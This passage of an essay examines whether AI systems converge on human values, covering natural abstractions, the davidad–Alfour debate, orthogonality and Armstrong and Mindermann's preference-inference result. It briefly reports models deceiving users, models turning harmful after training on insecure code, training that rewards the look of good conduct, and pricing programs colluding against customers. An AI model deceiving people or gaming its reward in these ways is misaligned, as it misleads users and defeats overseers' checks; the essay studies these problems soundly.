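*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (Kulveit, 2026) proposes a weaker explanation for such agreement. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both needed to swim fast without wasting energy. But their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks. Kulveit likewise expects learners to form similar concepts when their surroundings, pressures and designs are similar.

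Nearly all learners are under pressure to save memory. An exact description of an apple's atoms would take about 10²⁵ numbers, while the apple's position and momentum take only a handful, so Kulveit expects very different minds to treat apples as objects. He is less sure about goodness, which learners might agree on only because they share something that other minds lack.

The difference matters most when a system acts on its concept. Suppose a machine scores a million plans as we would, except that it gives the highest score to one terrible plan. Testing a thousand of them at random would almost certainly miss the error, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring plan would choose the terrible one every time. Adversarial images already show this problem in vision, where a search can find images that fool a classifier that is accurate on ordinary ones.

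Kulveit applies this to Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model that some people think learned a general concept of good. Kulveit doesn't know whether that concept is natural or only convergent. If it is natural, more capable systems should find it too, and giving them more responsibility would be safer. If it is only convergent, the model could be good in ordinary use and its successors could still go wrong under heavy optimisation.

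His main example is the network that processes images at several resolutions, which he takes to show that human-like visual concepts depend on the right architecture. But stronger attacks had already defeated that network most of the time, so it is better evidence that apparent agreement with human concepts can be fragile.

One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that the pressures behind convergence are close to universal, because almost any learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. Convergent abstractions would then be nearly as widespread as natural ones, and it is hard to say what the distinction adds. This is a good objection for concepts like apples and arithmetic, but a weaker one for morality. The same commenter guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably arrive at the concept of "good".

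Another commenter objected to the idea of natural abstractions itself. If concepts are clusters of similar things, they depend on how you measure similarity. For example, colours that are close when described by their red, green and blue values may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A defender replied that the theory uses measures of information, which stay the same when you convert one description into the other without losing anything. This avoids the problem of choosing a description, but as the objector answered, nobody has yet proved that one set of concepts is best for prediction in general.

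The commenters also suggested that learners' concepts can vary more in some environments than in others. A learner that only plays chess may have few good ways to represent the game. One that plays Age of Empires, a strategy game about building and fighting, has more ways to divide its world into concepts, so the ones it forms could depend more on what it happened to learn first. Another suggestion was to train one learner on a second learner's answers and see whether both extend those answers to new cases in the same way.

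### Are human values among the shared abstractions?

Wentworth thinks human values could be a natural abstraction, even though evolution assembled them messily from whatever instincts helped our ancestors survive. Trees are messy too, he argues, yet "tree" is a simple and useful concept. He thinks people "have values" in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a system with a good concept of a person should have a concept of what people value.

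The strongest reason to agree with him is that values help to predict people. A language model that didn't represent what people want would do badly at continuing a novel or an argument. But a concept that predicts people well has to cover what they actually want, including revenge and status, and has to vary with the people it describes. The model trained on text from before 1931 gave different answers from a modern one on most of the disputed moral questions researchers asked, and both may have been predicting their own sources well.

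AISafety.info is more cautious than Wentworth. It considers a particular moral code, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but thinks some parts of human values, or the things people's values are about, are more likely to be. If niceness or property rights were natural abstractions, a developer could perhaps teach them to a system using little data, even if the system had not already found them.

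In *Dialogue* (2026), a debate with Gabriel Alfour about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, the AI researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad) makes the much bolder claim that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, rather than just copying human opinion. Until about 2012, he thought that a system better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at morality. AlphaZero and similar programs later persuaded him that a system can have strategic skill without morality. He still thinks this is possible, but now believes that the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct their inconsistencies, which is how he thinks these models came to grasp goodness.

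Alfour doubts that people or models have found any such concept. He says models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt and often deceive him. Davidad agrees that models often deceive users. He blames this partly on training that rewards them for completing coding tasks and partly on hostile instructions. He compares the models to calculus students who understand differentiation but still make mistakes in an exam.

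Davidad's confidence came back largely through long conversations with language models. These conversations are weak evidence, because developers train the models to sound thoughtful about ethics, and a model that had only learned how people talk about goodness might make the same impression. Alfour also warns that long conversations with a model change a person's sense of what is plausible. It would be better evidence if models reached similar conclusions on dilemmas that were chosen in advance and had no agreed answer in the training text, and could defend those conclusions to people who disagreed.

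### Would moral beliefs converge under reflection?

The hopeful argument can hold even if people disagree now. Many moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes or on failing to consider other people's interests. If everyone reasoned for longer with better information, their views might grow closer, and a capable machine might reach those views sooner.

In the *Dialogue*, davidad cites the spread of rights to life and property, the rule of law and concern for animals as signs of such progress. Alfour answers that these rights have so many exceptions that people evidently don't understand them well. If morality were like calculating integrals, he says, there would be whole classes of moral problems with accepted solutions. Davidad points out that people could work out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, so morality may be at an earlier stage. He predicts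 that the classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032, so his view can be tested then.

Even real agreement among people might not extend to machines. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine the argument that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that undermines them. If people everywhere favour their own children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, that would explain their agreement without implying that any intelligent being would discover the same value. A commenter on Kulveit's post made a similar point by imagining intelligent insects whose life in colonies might give them a very different idea of what is good.

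Language models, though, begin with human moral views, which may make them more likely to reach human-like conclusions. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad thinks some models are already close enough to good values that further reflection will probably improve them. To test this, researchers could start several models from different moral views, let each reflect without seeing the others' conclusions, and check whether their views had moved closer together. The result wouldn't mean much if the models shared most of their training text and differed only in their prompts.

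### Skill and goals can vary separately

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would understand people well enough to manipulate them but have no reason to care about them.

Training makes game-playing programs better at whatever their score rewards. When Tomašev and colleagues changed stalemate in chess from a draw to a win, the same training method produced a program that pursued stalemate. If they had rewarded AlphaZero for losing, it would presumably have become extremely good at getting its own king checkmated. Greater skill at chess has not led any such program to evaluate whether its score rewards the right thing.

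However, these programs were narrow and could not represent any other goal. A machine that could think about its own goals might revise them. Bostrom's thesis also concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and gives little basis for predicting which ones a given kind of training will tend to produce. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the thesis in the abstract but rejects it as a prediction about systems descended from language models, arguing that human values are part of their basic structure.

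Human text probably makes some goals more likely than others. But it contains both kindness and cruelty, and developers have to select between them. The models that began recommending crimes after training on insecure code had learned from as much human writing as the well-behaved models they were made from.

### Knowing what people value and wanting it

A successful con artist needs to know what the victim loves and fears. In one sense, the con artist has learned the victim's values, but uses them to manipulate the victim without necessarily sharing them. A commenter on Kulveit's post drew the same distinction between moral concepts, which sort the world into categories, and moral instincts, which move people to act. Most people understand both selfishness and altruism without being fully committed to either.

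According to the hopeful argument, a system that already has a concept of human values comes to pursue those values during further training. Developers reward it for doing what people want, and using that concept is an easy way to score well. But the reward measures human values only indirectly, for example by whether a person approved of an answer after reading it for a minute. A system can score well by giving good answers or by giving answers that look good within a minute.

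Wentworth therefore thinks the training data must be good enough to lead the system to its concept of human values, but too noisy for the system to learn to predict the raters' mistakes instead. More data could make matters worse by revealing exactly how the raters differ from the ideal. Wentworth says there may be no data that meets both conditions. He expects deception to be the most common failure, though the system need not plan to deceive anyone. If developers keep the versions that appear to behave well, they may be selecting for the appearance of good behavior.

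If researchers could find the representation of human values inside a network, they might avoid the window by making it the system's target directly. *Convergence of abstractions* describes such a plan but calls it "far from a sufficient plan" for building safe superintelligence. Wentworth notes that nobody knows what form the representation would take, so researchers might not recognise it. The probes in earlier sections add to that worry, because a probe can find information that a network never uses to choose its actions. A direction that predicts moral judgments well on ordinary cases could still be the wrong thing to maximise.

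### One behaviour, several possible values

A machine also can't learn what people value just by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour can't reveal what they want unless you already know how they make mistakes.

Suppose someone chooses between cake and fruit every evening and always takes the cake. At least four explanations fit this behaviour perfectly.

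| What the person values | How the person chooses | Choice | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake more than fruit | Takes the better option | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit more than cake | Always takes the worse option | Cake | Fruit |
| Neither | Takes cake automatically | Cake | Either |
| Health, and so fruit | Gives in to temptation | Cake | Fruit |

Watching for another year wouldn't help, because all four accounts predict cake every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the problem remains even then.

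They describe a person with two parts. The reward function *R* says how good each action is in each situation, and the planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π

A rational person who wants *R* and a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite behave identically. Every possible reward function fits the behaviour if you choose a suitable planner, meaning a rule for how the person turns wants into actions. Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss, because whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

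Scientists usually handle this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, written *K*. Any explanation of the behaviour also gives you the behaviour itself, because you can run the planner on the reward. From there, a few more lines of code produce the account in which the person wants nothing and simply follows the policy π. So for any explanation (*p*, *R*),

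*K*(follow π, want nothing) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

where *c* is small in any reasonable programming language. By the same reasoning, reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few lines. Simplicity therefore can't reliably separate a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the account people would consider reasonable is more complex than these strange ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values would need to include how much of each price was a mistake.

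### Which assumptions would help?

People often agree about one another's preferences, so they must be relying on assumptions that don't come from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one in AI research is that people usually choose well but make random errors, so that the probability of an action *a* with value *u*(*a*) is proportional to exp(*u*(*a*)). Under this assumption, someone who chooses cake over fruit on 73% of evenings values cake about 1 unit more than fruit, because *e*/(1 + *e*) is about 0.73.

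This assumption rules out the person who always tries to choose badly, but it also treats every consistent mistake as a preference. Someone who wants to eat less sugar but gives in 73% of the time looks the same as someone who prefers cake. To tell them apart, you might also assume that people's calm, considered statements are better evidence of what they value than what they do when tempted. Most people would accept that for cake, but less readily for someone who praises charity in public and never gives.

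One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their argument would also undermine physics. You could "explain" any series of events with a law that merely lists them, yet physicists still make progress by looking for simple laws. Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. But two accounts of a person's values can make identical predictions and still imply that a helper should do opposite things, as in the cake example.

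A better objection is that a small difference in simplicity may be enough. The usual way of turning program length into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the sensible account of a person were the shortest, and reversing it took ten extra bits, the reversed account would be about a thousand (2¹⁰) times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to think that the sensible account is complex, but they don't prove that it is longer than the alternatives. The brain may contain something that works like a reward function, in which case describing it might be the shortest way to predict behaviour. Or the brain may have no clean division between wanting and planning, and then preferring simpler explanations would not produce one.

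Looking inside the brain would add evidence that behaviour leaves out. But Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would be enough to determine a person's preferences, and guessed that you would also need a rule for inferring preferences from the model. Such a rule would also be a normative assumption.

This result doesn't make value learning hopeless. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a later post by Armstrong, argues that such assumptions can pick out a reasonable reward function without being complicated. Human writing is also full of these assumptions. People describe temptation, regret, weakness and good advice, so a language model has far more evidence than a machine that only watches someone eat cake. Someone still has to decide which of these descriptions to trust, since people flatter themselves in writing.

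### How much should results from games change anyone's mind?

Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false. Suppose you give a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that capable learners converge on human values without human data. Let *a* be the probability of some new evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *b* its probability if it is false. By Bayes' rule, your new probability should be

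0.30*a* / (0.30*a* + 0.70*b*)

The numbers below are only for illustration.

| Evidence | *a* | *b* | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-taught program plays human chess openings | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Learners with no common source of values agree on human ones | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The chess result hardly changes the probability that values converge, because the rules of chess would lead a good program to sound openings either way. If values did not converge, agreement on values between learners with separate sources would be far more surprising than the chess result, so finding it would justify a much larger increase. If a proper test found no such agreement, the probability would fall from 0.30 to 0.16.

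In chess, shogi and Go, people supplied the goal. Because the results share this limitation, once you have counted one game, the others add very little evidence about values. By comparison, ten independent results as weak as the chess one would raise the probability to 0.42.

Someone who thinks values are just good strategies for living together would find games of cooperation more relevant. The self-taught pricing programs are some evidence for this view, although they cooperated at customers' expense.

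### Discovering values or learning them from people

People who hope that machines will converge on human values may mean that machines will discover those values unaided, or that machines can learn them from human data. Evidence about conventions weakens the first hope but has much less effect on the second.

A machine is very unlikely to guess all of a society's arbitrary customs, but it can easily learn them by asking. Suppose a society has twenty customs, each a choice between two equally good options. A machine that picks its own version of each has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of matching them all, but it could learn all twenty by asking a person twenty yes-or-no questions.

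DORA, a Diplomacy program trained without human data, settled on habits that made it a poor partner. A second program, penalized for departing from human play, largely avoided this problem. But both programs still played to win. The second learned from human data how people pursue that goal, and its designers didn't try to teach it what people care about beyond the game. Its success is therefore good evidence that machines can learn customs from people, but only indirect evidence that they can learn values.

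To teach values, developers would still need assumptions to separate what people want from their mistakes, a training signal that rewards more than the appearance of good conduct, and some assurance that the learned values would survive strong optimisation. The experiments with games and conventions show neither that this is impossible nor that it will happen without deliberate effort.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind question whether there is one set of values to teach. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they argue that acting well mostly means following the norms of a particular community and situation. A joke that is fine among friends may be wrong at a funeral, and communities may differ about where it is acceptable. On this view, a machine should learn how to behave in each setting and adjust as the norms change,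 instead of looking for universal values behind them.

This fits the experiments on social norms, where the need to cooperate was shared but the terms varied. It also makes human data essential, because nobody can work out a local norm from first principles. But local norms can be terrible. A machine that followed the accepted practice of the American South in 1850 would have helped return people who had escaped from slavery. Many people at the time, above all the enslaved, already condemned the practice, so a machine could have learned the objection from human data as well. It would still have needed some way to decide whom to listen to, and following local convention would have led it to choose wrongly.
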